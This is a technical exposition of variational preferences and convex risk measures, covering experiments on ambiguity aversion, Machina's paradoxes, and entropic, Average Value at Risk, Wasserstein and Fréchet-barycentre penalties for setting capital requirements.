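Economists compare two people's aversion to ambiguity using a definition from *Ambiguity Made Precise*, by Ghirardato and Marinacci (1997). Ann is more averse to ambiguity than Bob if, whenever she prefers an act to a constant, he does too. When they have the same utility function, this means that Ann never values an act more highly than Bob does.

For variational preferences, Ann is more averse to ambiguity than Bob exactly when her penalty is at most his for every model. A smaller penalty makes her more averse because it lowers the minimum. Conversely, if she is more averse, her V(f) is no higher than his for every act f, so her minimal penalty, which is the supremum of V(f) − E_p[u(f)] over all acts, is no higher either.

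If we double the penalty in the urn example to 1000(p − ½)², the value of the bet of 100 rises from 45 to 47.5. With 5000(p − ½)² it is worth 49.5. In the limit, every model except the even split has an infinite penalty, and the person values the bet at 50, as a maximiser of expected utility would. A heavy penalty therefore means that the person trusts the model at the centre. The word "penalty" can mislead, because a regulator who raises the penalties asks for less capital. Machina and Siniscalchi describe the criterion as a game against a malevolent Nature, who wants to minimise the person's expected utility but incurs a penalty c(p) for choosing p, so higher penalties protect the person.

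In multiplier preferences, the special case where c is a multiple of relative entropy, a single number sets the degree of trust. Strzalecki shows how to measure that number from observed choices in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*.

Ghirardato and Marinacci call a person ambiguity averse if the person is more averse to ambiguity than some maximiser of expected utility. Every variational preference passes this test because some model p has zero penalty, so V(f) is never above the expected utility of f under p. In 1999 Larry Epstein proposed a stricter test, which counts anyone whose choices depend only on probabilities as neutral, even if they distort those probabilities. He objected that Ghirardato and Marinacci's test classifies the Allais paradox as ambiguity aversion, although people in that experiment know all the probabilities and give too much weight to certainty. The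 disagreement affects how to interpret the experiments below, where distorted probabilities can look like a changing attitude to ambiguity.

Epstein also showed that a liking for mixtures need not produce Ellsberg's choices. His example uses another of Ellsberg's urns, with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. People typically prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". Suppose the lowest probability a person considers is 1/12 for red, 1/6 for black, 1/3 for "black or yellow" and 1/2 for "red or yellow". This person satisfies uncertainty aversion but makes the opposite choice both times, because the models considered do not all give red its known probability of 1/3. A penalty expresses aversion to the ambiguity in the urn only if it is also consistent with what people know about the urn.

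### Beliefs, taste or both

Maccheroni and colleagues interpret u as the person's attitude to risk and c as the attitude to ambiguity. But c also depends on the person's beliefs about which models are possible.

*The Structure of Variational Preferences* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2014) shows that when utility is bounded, the penalties consistent with a person's choices have a smallest member and a largest one. Every convex penalty between them fits those choices equally well, subject to a technical continuity condition. The smallest penalty describes the person's attitude to ambiguity, and the largest describes the uncertainty they perceive, because it is finite only on models they need to consider.

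In the urn example, if all payoffs lie between 0 and 100, the worst-case probability of red under the quadratic penalty is always between 0.4 and 0.6. Choices determine the penalty inside this range, but outside it they only set a lower limit. For the urn without red balls, the penalty could be 45, the original 125 or infinite without changing any choice. The largest penalty consistent with the person's choices is infinite outside the range, so on this reading the person perceives a probability of red between 0.4 and 0.6.

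If utility is unbounded, as when it is linear and stakes can be arbitrarily large, the smallest and largest penalties coincide. One function then has to represent both belief and taste. Suppose Ann and Bob start with the same penalty, and only Bob sees a thousand draws from the unknown urn, half of them red. His value for the bet moves towards 50 and his penalty rises. By the comparative definition he is now less averse to ambiguity than Ann, although only his information has changed. We therefore cannot tell from the theorem alone whether a low penalty reflects poor evidence or a cautious temperament.

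The smooth ambiguity model, which Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji introduced in 2005, separates belief from taste by construction. It assigns a probability to each candidate model and averages φ(E_p[u(f)]) over the models, where φ is concave for a person averse to ambiguity. The probabilities represent belief and the curvature of φ represents taste. To measure them separately, an observer has to know how the person would bet on which model is right. This is easy with an urn that someone can open afterwards, but harder with a flood model that nobody can confirm.

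### Does aversion stay constant?

Experimenters can test weak certainty independence by raising a person's chance of winning by 25 percentage points whatever the urn contains. The value of the bet should then rise by a quarter of the prize, a property economists call constant absolute ambiguity aversion.

*Testing constant absolute and relative ambiguity aversion* (Baillon and Placido, 2019) reports the first tests of it. The researchers recruited 78 people at Erasmus University Rotterdam and excluded eight who repeatedly chose options that were plainly worse. The urn held ten balls that were yellow or green in unknown proportions, five red balls and five black ones. Participants compared a 30-euro bet on yellow with lotteries that paid 30 euros with a known probability, so that the researchers could find the probability at which each participant switched. The researchers then added red to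 the winning colours, which raised the chance of winning by exactly 0.25, and later black as well, which raised it by exactly 0.5 in total. They repeated the procedure with green instead of yellow.

On average, the matching probabilities rose by 0.02 to 0.04 more than the theory predicts. The participants became less averse to ambiguity as their prospects improved. With a 5% margin for error, 31 of the 70 showed decreasing aversion, 29 constant aversion and 10 increasing aversion. Only 29 participants were clearly averse to ambiguity. Of these, 15 showed decreasing aversion, 10 constant and 4 increasing.

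The average gaps are small enough for distorted probabilities to explain them, as Baillon and Placido acknowledge. Paying each participant for one randomly selected choice is another concern, because it turns the whole experiment into a mixture of bets on yellow and bets on green. A participant who sees it that way is already hedged and has no reason to avoid ambiguity. In *Randomize at your own Risk*, Baillon, Halevy and Li (2021) estimate that about half of ambiguity-averse subjects combine their choices like this. Baillon and Placido drew the choice to be paid before the session began, which may reduce the problem but may not eliminate it.

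A second part of the experiment is harder to reconcile with graded penalties. Under variational preferences V is concave, and a bet that never pays is worth nothing, so halving the chance of winning in every state should leave at least half the value. In the quadratic example, the full bet is worth 45 and a bet of 50, half the size, is worth 23.75, which is more than half as much. Baillon and Placido found that the matching probability fell to slightly less than half. The gap was 0.03 in comparisons that are sensitive to distorted probabilities and 0.01 in the most robust ones. A gap of 0.01 is tiny, but a graded penalty predicts a gap in the other direction, if any. Maxmin expected utility, which predicts exactly half, comes closer.

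Other experiments agree only in part. *Ellsberg Re-revisited*, whose subjects included policy makers as well as students, reports decreasing absolute aversion but constant relative aversion, so halving the chances does halve the value. In *Testing Ambiguity Models through the Measurement of Probabilities for Gains and Losses*, Baillon and Bleichrodt (2015) used stock indices instead of urns and found that people avoided ambiguity for likely gains but sought it for unlikely ones. Variational preferences rule out seeking ambiguity, so the theory can describe at most part of this behaviour.

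### Letting the penalty depend on wealth

Xue (2012) weakens the axiom to allow for decreasing aversion in *Three representations of preferences with decreasing absolute uncertainty aversion*. If a person prefers an act to a constant, the preference must survive when both improve by the same amount, but it need not survive when both get worse. The criterion becomes

V(f) = min over p of { E_p[u(f)] + c(E_p[u(f)], p) },

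where the penalty on a model rises, or at least does not fall, with the expected utility under it.

Xue's example is an urn with 33 red balls and 67 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A risk-neutral person chooses between a bet that pays 100 dollars on red and one that pays 100 dollars on black, and also receives t dollars whatever happens. Under variational preferences, the choice cannot depend on t. Under Xue's axioms, the person may choose red when t is zero and black when t is 10,000, because a richer person can tolerate the ambiguity in exchange for what is likely a better chance of winning.

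Like the quasi-convex risk measures, the new penalty drops cash invariance. With decreasing aversion, adding ten units of utility in every state raises the value by at least ten. Under cash subadditivity, the property proposed for uncertain interest rates, the increase is at most ten. The experiments therefore do not support cash subadditivity as a description of attitudes to ambiguity, although its financial justification does not depend on them.

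Extra money is also different from extra utility when people are risk averse. Baillon and Placido identified 22 risk-averse participants whose attitude to risk did not change with wealth. They inferred that, with greater wealth, ten would become more averse to ambiguity, nine would stay the same and three would become less averse. This complication does not arise for a capital requirement expressed in cash, which corresponds to linear utility.

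### Machina's examples

Ellsberg's bets have only two possible payoffs. Mark Machina constructed examples with three or more payoffs in which plausible choices contradict most theories of ambiguity, including the variational theory.

One example uses two urns and payoffs of 0, m and 100 dollars, where m is the sure amount that a person finds as good as an even chance of 0 or 100. Each urn holds one red ball and two others that are black or white in unknown proportions. In the low urn, red pays 100, black pays 0 and white pays m. In the high urn, red pays 0, black pays m and white pays 100. The ambiguity is therefore between the two lower payoffs in the low urn and between the two higher payoffs in the high urn. A person who worries less about ambiguity when the payoffs are good would prefer the high urn.

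Variational preferences do not allow this. With utility 0 for nothing and 1 for 100 dollars, m has utility ½.

| The two unknown balls | Expected utility, low urn | Expected utility, high urn |
|---|---|---|
| Both black | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| One of each | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Both white | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The criterion uses only the expected utility in each state, so it assigns both urns the same value whatever the penalty. The smooth model and maxmin expected utility fail to distinguish the urns for the same reason. *Ambiguity Aversion With Three Outcomes Comment* describes an attempt to run a three-outcome thought experiment of Machina's with real subjects and without deception. It concludes that the results, together with earlier tests, count against many theories of ambiguity.

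Those earlier tests used a set of examples that Machina published in 2009 to challenge Choquet expected utility, a theory that replaces probabilities with weights that need not be additive. L'Haridon and Placido (2010) report in *Betting on Machina's reflection example* that over 70% of their subjects violated tail-separability, the implication of the theory that this example tests. Baillon, L'Haridon and Placido (2011) then proved in *Ambiguity models and the machina paradoxes* that the examples also contradict variational preferences, maxmin expected utility and the smooth model.

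*Vector Expected Utility and Attitudes Toward Variation* (Siniscalchi, 2009) presents a theory that can accommodate Machina's 2009 examples. It takes an act's expected utility under a baseline model and adds an adjustment for how strongly the act varies with each source of ambiguity. If the adjustment is concave and never positive, the preferences are variational and still conflict with the examples. To fit them, the adjustment must be non-positive but not concave, so the person no longer has a general preference for mixing. This person is still averse to ambiguity in the sense of Ghirardato and Marinacci, but the corresponding risk measure is no longer convex.

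In *A Bayesian approach to the Machina paradox*, Joffily and van de Laar instead keep ordinary probabilities and attribute the choices in both Ellsberg's and Machina's experiments to subjects' pessimistic prior beliefs about outcomes they have not observed. If they are right, much of what c measures in these experiments is belief rather than aversion to ambiguity.

### Is the aversion rational?

Evidence that people violate the axioms does not settle whether a capital rule should satisfy them, because a regulator need not imitate experimental subjects. For a capital rule, it matters more whether avoiding ambiguity is reasonable, and the main difficulty there concerns new information.

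The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. A person who uses maxmin expected utility over every possible split of the 60 values a bet that pays 100 on "black or yellow" at 66.7, because 60 of the 90 balls are certain to win. The same person values a bet that pays 100 on "red or yellow" at 33.3, because there may be no yellow balls.

Suppose the person will first hear whether the ball is yellow and can then choose between red and black, with yellow winning in either case. If the ball is not yellow, the updated probability of red lies between 1/3 and 1, and that of black between 0 and 2/3. The person then chooses red, which amounts to betting on "red or yellow". The free information therefore lowers the value, as judged in advance, from 66.7 to 33.3, and the person would pay up to 33.3 not to receive it.

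Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature: A Critical Assessment*, consider such consequences absurd and conclude that Ellsberg's choices are not a rational response to ambiguity. Their simpler explanation is that people learn to be suspicious of bets with unknown odds, because in ordinary life the person offering the bet may have rigged it, and then misapply this habit in a laboratory where nobody is cheating.

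Siniscalchi replied the same year in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, arguing that the apparent absurdities reflect trade-offs that arise naturally under ambiguity. In the urn example, a person who learns that the ball is not yellow can keep to the original plan and choose black, which lets the choice depend on what yellow would have paid, or can ignore that payoff and abandon the plan. Someone who insists on both keeping plans and ignoring payoffs that can no longer occur has to give up Ellsberg's choices. Machina and Siniscalchi acknowledge in their survey that no way of updating ambiguity-averse preferences avoids such conflicts in every case.

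In *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, Nehring (2009) agrees with the critics that existing theories fail to justify Ellsberg's choices, but rejects their view that ambiguity should make no difference. He proposes that a rational person seeks decisions that are robust across the plausible models, instead of avoiding ambiguity for its own sake. He argues that robustness depends on which options are available, so a person who seeks it can legitimately violate the usual consistency conditions. This defence does not directly apply to a convex risk measure, which gives each position a fixed number regardless of the alternatives.

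## Penalties centred on one reference model

The axioms allow many penalties. The simplest assign zero to a single reference model P and penalise every other model according to its distance from P. Dividing that distance by an aversion parameter γ controls the degree of caution. A larger γ reduces the penalties on the other models and so raises the required capital.

### Relative entropy

When relative entropy measures the distance, the supremum has an explicit formula:

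sup over Q of { E_Q[L] − KL(Q|P)/γ } = (1/γ) log E_P[exp(γL)].

This is the entropic risk measure. To derive it, take the model Q* that reweights P by exp(γL):

dQ*/dP = exp(γL) / E_P[exp(γL)].

If γ is 0.05, this raises the probability of a loss of 120 relative to a loss of 100 by a factor of 2.7. Writing out the relative entropy of any model Q with respect to Q* and rearranging gives

E_Q[L] − KL(Q|P)/γ = (1/γ) log E_P[exp(γL)] − KL(Q|Q*)/γ.

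The first term on the right does not depend on Q. The relative entropy in the last term is never negative and is zero only when Q equals Q*. The first term is therefore the supremum, and Q* is the worst-case model.

The insurer in the flood example used γ = 1/90 but considered only three models. If it considers every possible probability of a flood, the formula gives 16.7 for cover of 100 and 54.0 for cover of 200, compared with 16 and 54 before. The worst-case probabilities of a flood are 25% and 51%.

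For a normal loss, multiplying the density by exp(γL) raises the mean by γ times the variance and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. Suppose the loss has mean 100 and standard deviation 10, and γ is 0.05. The worst-case mean is then 105. The relative entropy is 5²/200 = 0.125, so the penalty is 0.125/0.05 = 2.5 and the risk is 105 − 2.5 = 102.5. In general, the risk of a normal loss is its mean plus γ/2 times its variance.

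The entropic risk measure approaches the expected loss under P as γ falls to zero, and the largest loss possible under P as γ grows. Föllmer and Knispel also point out that it is additive for independent positions. A hundred independent losses like the one above need capital of 10,250, exactly a hundred times the capital for one, so pooling them does not reduce the capital an insurer needs per loss.

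The formula gives a finite capital requirement only if E_P[exp(γL)] is finite. For a lognormal loss, a common model for large insurance claims, this expectation is infinite for every γ > 0, so the capital requirement is infinite too.

### Other divergences and Average Value at Risk

Relative entropy belongs to a family of penalties of the form E_P[h(dQ/dP)], where h is a convex function with its minimum of zero at 1. These penalties are called divergences. For each of them, one can replace the search over all models with a search over a single number z:

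ρ(X) = inf over z of { z + E_P[h*(L − z)] }, where h*(y) = sup over x ≥ 0 of { xy − h(x) }.

For any Q and z, the penalised expected loss equals z + E_P[(L − z)·dQ/dP − h(dQ/dP)]. By the definition of h*, this is at most z + E_P[h*(L − z)]. Convex duality shows that the smallest such bound over z equals the largest penalised expected loss over Q.

In economic terms, the formula describes a holder who sets aside a sure amount z now and evaluates the remaining loss L − z with the convex cost function h*. With the sign reversed, it is the optimised certainty equivalent of Ben-Tal and Teboulle, the value of an uncertain income to someone who can choose how much of it to take as a sure amount today. For relative entropy, h*(y) is (exp(γy) − 1)/γ, and minimising over z gives the entropic formula again.

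Average Value at Risk, also known as expected shortfall, comes from a very different h, which is zero up to 1/λ and infinite beyond it. The penalty then admits, free of charge, every model that multiplies P's probabilities by at most 1/λ. At the 5% level the largest factor is 20. The worst-case model multiplies the probabilities of the worst 5% of outcomes by 20 and gives the rest zero probability, so the capital is the average loss over those outcomes. The formula becomes

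min over z of { z + E_P[max(L − z, 0)]/λ },

and the ordinary Value at Risk is a z that attains the minimum. For the normal loss above, Value at Risk is 116.4 and Average Value at Risk is 120.6.

Average Value at Risk is coherent and corrects both faults we saw in Value at Risk with the two bonds. With everything in one bond, the average loss over the worst 5% of outcomes is 80, and splitting the money lowers it to 51.6. If the single bond could lose a million, the average would be 800,000.

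A third choice is h(x) = (x − 1)²/(2γ), which penalises the squared difference between dQ/dP and 1. For the normal loss with γ = 0.05, it gives a risk of 102.49, almost the same as with relative entropy. The choice between these two penalties matters mainly for the tails of the loss distribution. If the loss is lognormal with the same mean and standard deviation, the squared penalty still gives a risk of about 102.5, while relative entropy gives an infinite one.

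The two penalties also treat favourable outcomes differently. The worst-case model under relative entropy makes small losses less likely but never rules them out, whereas under the squared penalty it gives zero probability to losses below about 80. Melo (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Rational Inattention*, finds the same contrast for a person who must spend effort to get information and also doubts the prior probabilities. The worst-case prior can give some states zero probability under Average Value at Risk or certain power divergences, but not under relative entropy.

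### Moving the outcomes

A divergence changes the probabilities of outcomes that P already allows. The Wasserstein distance W2 instead measures how far the outcomes themselves move. Let each candidate model be a distribution for the size of the loss L, and let the penalty be W2(Q, P)²/(2γ). In terms of quantile functions, the penalised expected loss is

∫ [ g_Q(s) − (g_Q(s) − g_P(s))²/(2γ) ] ds, with s running from 0 to 1.

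We can maximise this separately at each level s. Raising the quantile by d adds d to the expected loss and costs d²/(2γ), so the best choice is d = γ at every level. The worst-case model is P shifted upwards by γ, and the risk is

E_P[L] + γ − γ²/(2γ) = E_P[L] + γ/2.

If γ is 20, the normal loss with mean 100 has a worst-case mean of 120 and a penalty of 400/40 = 10, so the risk is 110. For an insurer who bears half of the loss, each unit of shift in the mean adds only half a unit to the expected loss. The worst-case shift is then 10 and the risk is 52.5, which is less than half of 110. The measure is therefore not coherent, although it is convex.

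The standard deviation does not appear in the formula at all. The following table compares the measures for four reference models.

| Reference model for the loss | Entropic, γ = 0.05 | Average Value at Risk, 5% | W2 penalty, γ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 100 | 100 | 100 | 110 |
| Normal, mean 100, standard deviation 10 | 102.5 | 120.6 | 110 |
| Normal, mean 100, standard deviation 30 | 122.5 | 161.9 | 110 |
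| Lognormal, mean 100, standard deviation 10 | Infinite | 122.3 | 110 |

The first row shows the difference most clearly. If P puts the loss at exactly 100, relative entropy excludes every other value, and no γ can raise the capital above 100. The W2 penalty allows a loss of 120 but penalises it according to its distance from 100. Cash invariance still holds, because a position that loses 100 whatever happens has the same payoff wherever the outcomes are moved, and so still needs exactly 100.

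The exclusion matters in practice when P comes from data. Suppose a bank uses its last 500 daily losses as the reference model and gives each a probability of 1/500. A relative entropy penalty allows models that reweight those losses, but it rules out any model in which a loss can exceed the largest of them. Average Value at Risk has the same limitation.

Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, defend a restriction of this kind because they want to guard only against models that are hard to distinguish from P with a finite amount of data. In their continuous-time setting, a candidate model with finite entropy relative to P can change the average direction of a random process but not its volatility, which an observer could in principle measure from any continuous stretch of the path.

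This defence is weaker for rare events. Suppose an event has probability zero under P and 1 in 1,000 under Q. The relative entropy of Q with respect to P is infinite, because a single occurrence would refute P. But a sample of 100 observations would probably not contain the event, so the two models can be hard to tell apart in practice.

The W2 penalty has a different limitation. It requires a meaningful distance between outcomes, which exists for amounts of money or river heights but not for a list of firms that might default.

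The two aversion parameters also have different units. Relative entropy is a pure number, so its γ must be per unit of money to make the penalty an amount of money. The squared W2 distance between two loss distributions is in squared money, so its γ is an amount of money. Switching from euros to thousands of euros multiplies the entropic γ by 1,000 and divides the W2 γ by 1,000. Comparing the values 0.05 and 20 is therefore not a way to tell which rule is more cautious. For the normal loss with standard deviation 10, a W2 penalty with γ = 5 gives the same worst-case model and the same capital as the entropic measure with γ = 0.05. If the standard deviation rises to 30, the entropic capital becomes 122.5 and the W2 capital stays at 102.5.

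### Charging for distance or limiting it

Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought relative entropy into macroeconomics in 2001 to describe people who do not fully trust their model of the economy. In their multiplier form, a person values a choice by the minimum, over all models, of expected utility plus θ times relative entropy, where θ corresponds to 1/γ. In their constraint form, the person puts no penalty on models whose relative entropy is at most some radius c, and ignores all others. This is a case of maxmin expected utility, and the corresponding risk measure is coherent.

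For a normal loss with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the constraint form requires capital of μ + σ√(2c). If c is 0.125, the loss with mean 100 and standard deviation 10 needs 105, and the worst-case model is the same one as in the multiplier form with γ = 0.05. The capital is 2.5 higher because the constraint form does not subtract a penalty. Föllmer and Knispel give the general relation:

sup over Q with KL(Q|P) ≤ c of E_Q[L] = min over γ > 0 of { c/γ + (1/γ) log E_P[exp(γL)] }.

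The minimising γ is the inverse of the Lagrange multiplier on the constraint. The two forms can rank positions differently because this γ depends on the position.

Suppose the standard deviation is 30. The constraint form with c = 0.125 now requires 115, and the matching γ falls from 0.05 to 0.017. The multiplier form keeps γ at 0.05 and requires 122.5. Given a choice between this uncertain loss and a certain loss of 118, a person using the constraint form prefers the uncertain loss, while a person using the multiplier form prefers the certain one.

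QuantEcon's *Risk and Model Uncertainty* illustrates the same dependence with two equally likely states and logarithmic utility. A radius of 0.25 matches θ = 0.42 for a plan that provides consumption of 2 in one state and 1 in the other, but θ = 0.67 for a plan that provides 3 and 1. One can choose θ so that the indifference curves of the two forms touch at a given uncertain plan, but the curves differ elsewhere.

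The indifference curves of the constraint form also have a kink where consumption is the same in both states, because this form adds capital for small risks in proportion to their size. With the numbers above, a normal risk with a standard deviation of 1 adds 0.5 to the capital under the constraint form and 0.025 under the multiplier form. For large risks the multiplier form adds more, because the amount it adds grows with the square of the standard deviation.

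The two forms also differ for large portfolios. For n independent copies of the original loss, the multiplier form requires 102.5 per loss whatever n is. The constraint form requires 100 + 5/√n, which is 105 for one loss and 100.5 for a hundred. The constraint's radius limits the relative entropy of the model for the whole portfolio, so when there are many losses, the worst-case model can shift each one only slightly. Under the multiplier form, the worst-case model shifts every loss by 5, and its total relative entropy grows with n. An insurer who thinks independent errors in many separate models are unlikely to all go in the same direction has a reason to prefer the constraint form.

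Hansen and colleagues prove that, within a single decision problem, a solution of the constraint problem also solves the multiplier problem for some θ. The converse holds if one can exchange the order of maximising over plans and minimising over models. This equivalence concerns the chosen plan, and the matching θ may change when the available plans change.

In their slides *Constraint and Multiplier Preferences* (LPH and TJS, 2016), Hansen and Sargent say that the constraint form interests them more than the multiplier form. The radius has a statistical meaning, since relative entropy is closely linked to how easily data can distinguish two models, and it is natural to hold the radius fixed when comparing plans. Whether a value of θ is large or small depends on the utility function, the plans and the reference model. They still solve the multiplier problem first because it is easier, then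 adjust θ until the worst-case model has the required relative entropy.

### Ambiguity aversion or extra risk aversion

The entropic formula creates a problem of interpretation for multiplier preferences. It implies that

min over p of { E_p[u(f)] + θ KL(p|P) } = −θ log E_P[exp(−u(f)/θ)].

The right-hand side ranks acts in the same order as the expected value of −exp(−u(f)/θ) under P. This is ordinary expected utility with a single trusted model and a more concave utility function.

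Suppose Ann is risk neutral but doubts P, with γ = 0.05. Bob trusts P completely and has the utility function −exp(−0.05x) for a payoff x. Both consider the normal loss as bad as a sure loss of 102.5, and they make the same choice between any two positions whose payoffs depend only on the state. An insurer with Bob's preferences would charge a premium of 102.5 to cover this loss even if it knew the probabilities exactly. The capital figure alone therefore cannot show whether a rule allows for doubt about the model.

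Strzalecki gives a pair of decision makers like this in a 2008 draft of his paper on multiplier preferences. He shows that any maximiser of expected utility whose utility is bounded above also fits the multiplier form, with any value of θ. Choices of this kind therefore do not restrict θ, and an economist who estimates it from them has to assume part of the answer.

The distinction matters for policy because the measured benefit of removing model uncertainty depends on which description an analyst picks, although both fit the same behaviour. If a study established that P was correct, Ann would need only 100 in capital, while Bob would still need 102.5 because he never doubted P. Hansen and colleagues treat the equivalence as an advantage, since it lets them solve a problem in its easiest form and interpret it in another. That is reasonable for computation, but an analyst cannot use the equivalence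 to determine which interpretation is true.

Doubt about P does not affect bets with known probabilities, so these bets can separate the two explanations. Strzalecki shows how to do this with Ellsberg's urns. The amount a person accepts in place of a bet on the known urn reveals the curvature of u. Given u, the amount they accept in place of a bet on the unknown urn reveals θ.

For example, suppose a person values a bet that pays 100 on red from the unknown urn at 45 and is indifferent between betting on red and on black. If the same bet on the known urn is also worth 45 to them, risk aversion explains the whole discount and θ is infinite. If it is worth 50, their choices fit linear utility with γ of about 0.004. This calculation assumes that one number describes the curvature of u. Measuring a more flexible utility function requires more bets with known odds.

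Objective probabilities are not necessary. Strzalecki also considers two subjective sources of uncertainty, such as share prices at home and abroad, where a person distrusts the model of only one. Comparing bets on the two sources can then replace the comparison between urns. But if the person has some doubt about both models, this method measures only the extra aversion to one source, and the remaining doubt looks like risk aversion.

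The exact equivalence with expected utility holds only for relative entropy. Strzalecki proves that variational preferences have the multiplier form if and only if they satisfy Savage's sure-thing principle and a technical continuity axiom, provided at least three separate events matter to the person. The principle requires that if two acts have the same payoff in some event, changing that common payoff never changes their ranking. The entropic measure satisfies it because E_P[exp(γL)] is a sum over states, so the common part cancels when two acts are compared.

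Average Value at Risk violates the principle. Take three equally likely states and a level of 2/3, so that the capital is the average of the two largest losses. Position A loses 0 in the first state and 6 in the second, and position B loses 4 in both. If both positions lose nothing in the third state, A needs capital of 3 and B needs 4. If both lose 10 there, A needs 8 and B needs 7, so the ranking reverses. Someone who observed such a reversal in a person's choices could reject expected utility, but could not conclude that the person doubts P. All divergence measures depend only on the distribution of the loss under P. A person who knows P and distorts its probabilities could therefore make the same choices, and would count as neutral towards ambiguity by Epstein's stricter test.

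The W2 penalty provides different evidence because it depends on how the loss responds to changes in the underlying outcome. Suppose P makes the height of a river uniform between 0 and 100. One contract loses an amount equal to the height. Another loses twice the height up to 50, and 200 minus twice the height above that. Both losses are uniform between 0 and 100 under P, so any given divergence measure requires the same capital for both. With a W2 penalty on the height and γ = 20, the first contract requires 60 and the second 79.3, because the second loss changes twice as fast with the height. If we knew that a person's reference model was P, a preference for the first contract would be evidence that they doubted the model, since no attitude to risk under P could explain the preference.

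## A penalty built from several experts' models

A manager who has several experts' models, instead of one trusted model to use as the reference model, must first construct a centre from them. Papayiannis and Yannacopoulos do this with Fréchet risk measures, which they name after Maurice Fréchet, who in 1948 extended the mean and the variance to spaces whose points have distances between them but cannot be added.

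### From the models to the capital

The inputs are the experts' models P₁, …, Pₙ, weights w₁, …, wₙ that sum to one, and a distance d between models. The models describe a risk factor Z, such as the height of a river, and the loss on each position is a function of Z, L = Φ(Z). The construction has four steps.

1. For each candidate model Q, compute the Fréchet function F(Q) = Σ wᵢ d(Q, Pᵢ)², the weighted average of the squared distances from Q to the experts' models.
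2. Find the model B that minimises F. This is the barycentre, and V = F(B) is the Fréchet variance.
3. Subtract V, so that the barycentre has a penalty of zero.
4. Divide by 2γ and take the supremum:

ρ(X) = sup over Q of { E_Q[L] − (F(Q) − V)/(2γ) }.

The two experts' normal models have means of 80 and 120, each with a standard deviation of 10. When the experts have equal weights, the distance is W2, L = Z and γ = 20, normal candidates with the same standard deviation give these values.

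| Candidate's mean | F(Q) | F(Q) − V | Penalty | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 800 | 400 | 10 | 70 |
| 100 | 400 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 120 | 800 | 400 | 10 | 110 |
| 140 | 2,000 | 1,600 | 40 | 100 |

The barycentre has a mean of 100 and the risk is 110. Here the worst-case model is the second expert's, but with γ = 30 the worst-case model would have a mean of 130, which neither expert proposed.

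Papayiannis and Yannacopoulos prove that the risk is never below the expected loss under the barycentre and never falls when γ rises. It approaches that expected loss as γ shrinks to zero, and the largest possible loss as γ grows. Their general definition, which includes the constraint form, replaces F(Q) − V with any increasing function of it that starts at zero. They also define a coherent version, which allows every model whose F(Q) is at most a chosen limit, without penalty.

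### Reasons for penalising dispersion

Papayiannis and Yannacopoulos argue that "high dispersion of models must be penalized" because all the experts describe the same phenomenon. They compare the barycentre to a least-squares estimate. Petracou, Xepapadeas and Yannacopoulos (2022), in *Decision Making Under Model Uncertainty*, develop the comparison by treating the experts' models as incomplete observations of the true one. They add that a large Fréchet variance indicates a situation that nobody can model well and where decisions may turn out badly, which a person averse to uncertainty would dislike.

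These arguments concern different quantities. F(Q) measures how far a candidate model is from the experts' models, while V, which the formula subtracts, measures how far the experts' models are from each other.

Petracou and colleagues also give a reason, independent of penalties, for choosing the barycentre. The issuers of a catastrophe bond, which passes the risk of a disaster to investors, must agree on one model of the loss. Suppose each of them accepts a proposed model Q with probability exp(−c·d(Q, Pᵢ)²), independently of the others. The probability that all accept is exp(−c Σ d(Q, Pᵢ)²), which is largest when Q is the equally weighted barycentre. The barycentre is therefore a good compromise, but it need not be accurate.

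### Averaging quantiles

For a single risk factor and the distance W2, the Fréchet function splits into two parts. Let g be the quantile function of Q, let gᵢ be that of Pᵢ, and let g_B = Σ wᵢgᵢ. At every level s,

Σ wᵢ(g − gᵢ)² = (g − g_B)² + Σ wᵢ(g_B − gᵢ)².

The cross term 2(g − g_B) Σ wᵢ(g_B − gᵢ) vanishes because weighted deviations from an average sum to zero. Integrating over s gives

F(Q) = W2(Q, B)² + V,

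where B is the model with quantile function g_B. An average of nondecreasing functions is nondecreasing, so g_B is a valid quantile function and B is the barycentre. To find its median, for example, one averages the experts' medians. *Estimating the Wasserstein barycenter of one-dimensional distributions under sparse sampling* (2026) uses this rule to turn the estimation of a barycentre into the estimation of average quantiles.

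The penalty is therefore W2(Q, B)²/(2γ), the same penalty a manager would use if B were the only model. In the table above, a candidate with mean 140 is 40 away from the barycentre, so the third column shows 40² = 1,600.

The decomposition works because replacing each model on the line by its quantile function preserves all distances, so the models behave like points in flat space. *Generalized Wasserstein Barycenters* (2024) explains this. Le Gouic, Paris and colleagues (2019) point out in *Fast convergence of empirical barycenters in Alexandrov spaces and the Wasserstein space* that W2 space is positively curved when there are several risk factors. F(Q) can then be smaller than W2(Q, B)² + V.

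The gap can be large. Suppose two experts agree that two factors are normal and uncorrelated, with the same means, but one gives them standard deviations of 10 and 1 and the other gives 1 and 10. With equal weights, both factors have a standard deviation of 5.5 under the barycentre, and V is 40.5. A candidate in which each factor has a standard deviation of 7.1 and their correlation is 0.98 has a squared distance of 40.5 from the barycentre, but F(Q) − V is only 15.9. A manager who kept the barycentre and discarded the experts' models would penalise this candidate more than twice as heavily, and might hold too little capital against the factors rising together.

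The means still decompose exactly in any number of dimensions, so the difficulty affects only the shapes of the distributions. It does not arise for losses linear in the factors.

### Averaging logarithms

Relative entropy is not a squared distance, so Papayiannis and Yannacopoulos average KL(Q|Pᵢ) itself and divide by γ instead of 2γ. Let q and pᵢ be the densities of Q and Pᵢ. Then

Σ wᵢ KL(Q|Pᵢ) = E_Q[ log q − Σ wᵢ log pᵢ ] = KL(Q|G) − log C.

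Here C is the integral of the weighted geometric mean p₁^w₁ ⋯ pₙ^wₙ, and G is the model whose density is that geometric mean divided by C. *Geometric and Arithmetic Likelihood Aggregation for Diffusions with Heterogeneous Volatility* (Vecer, 2026) lists this identity among the classical ones for pooling opinions. Since KL(Q|G) is zero only at Q = G, the average reaches its minimum, −log C, at the barycentre G.

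Subtracting the constant leaves the penalty KL(Q|G)/γ. The formula for a single reference model then gives the weighted entropic risk measure:

ρ(X) = (1/γ) log E_G[exp(γL)].

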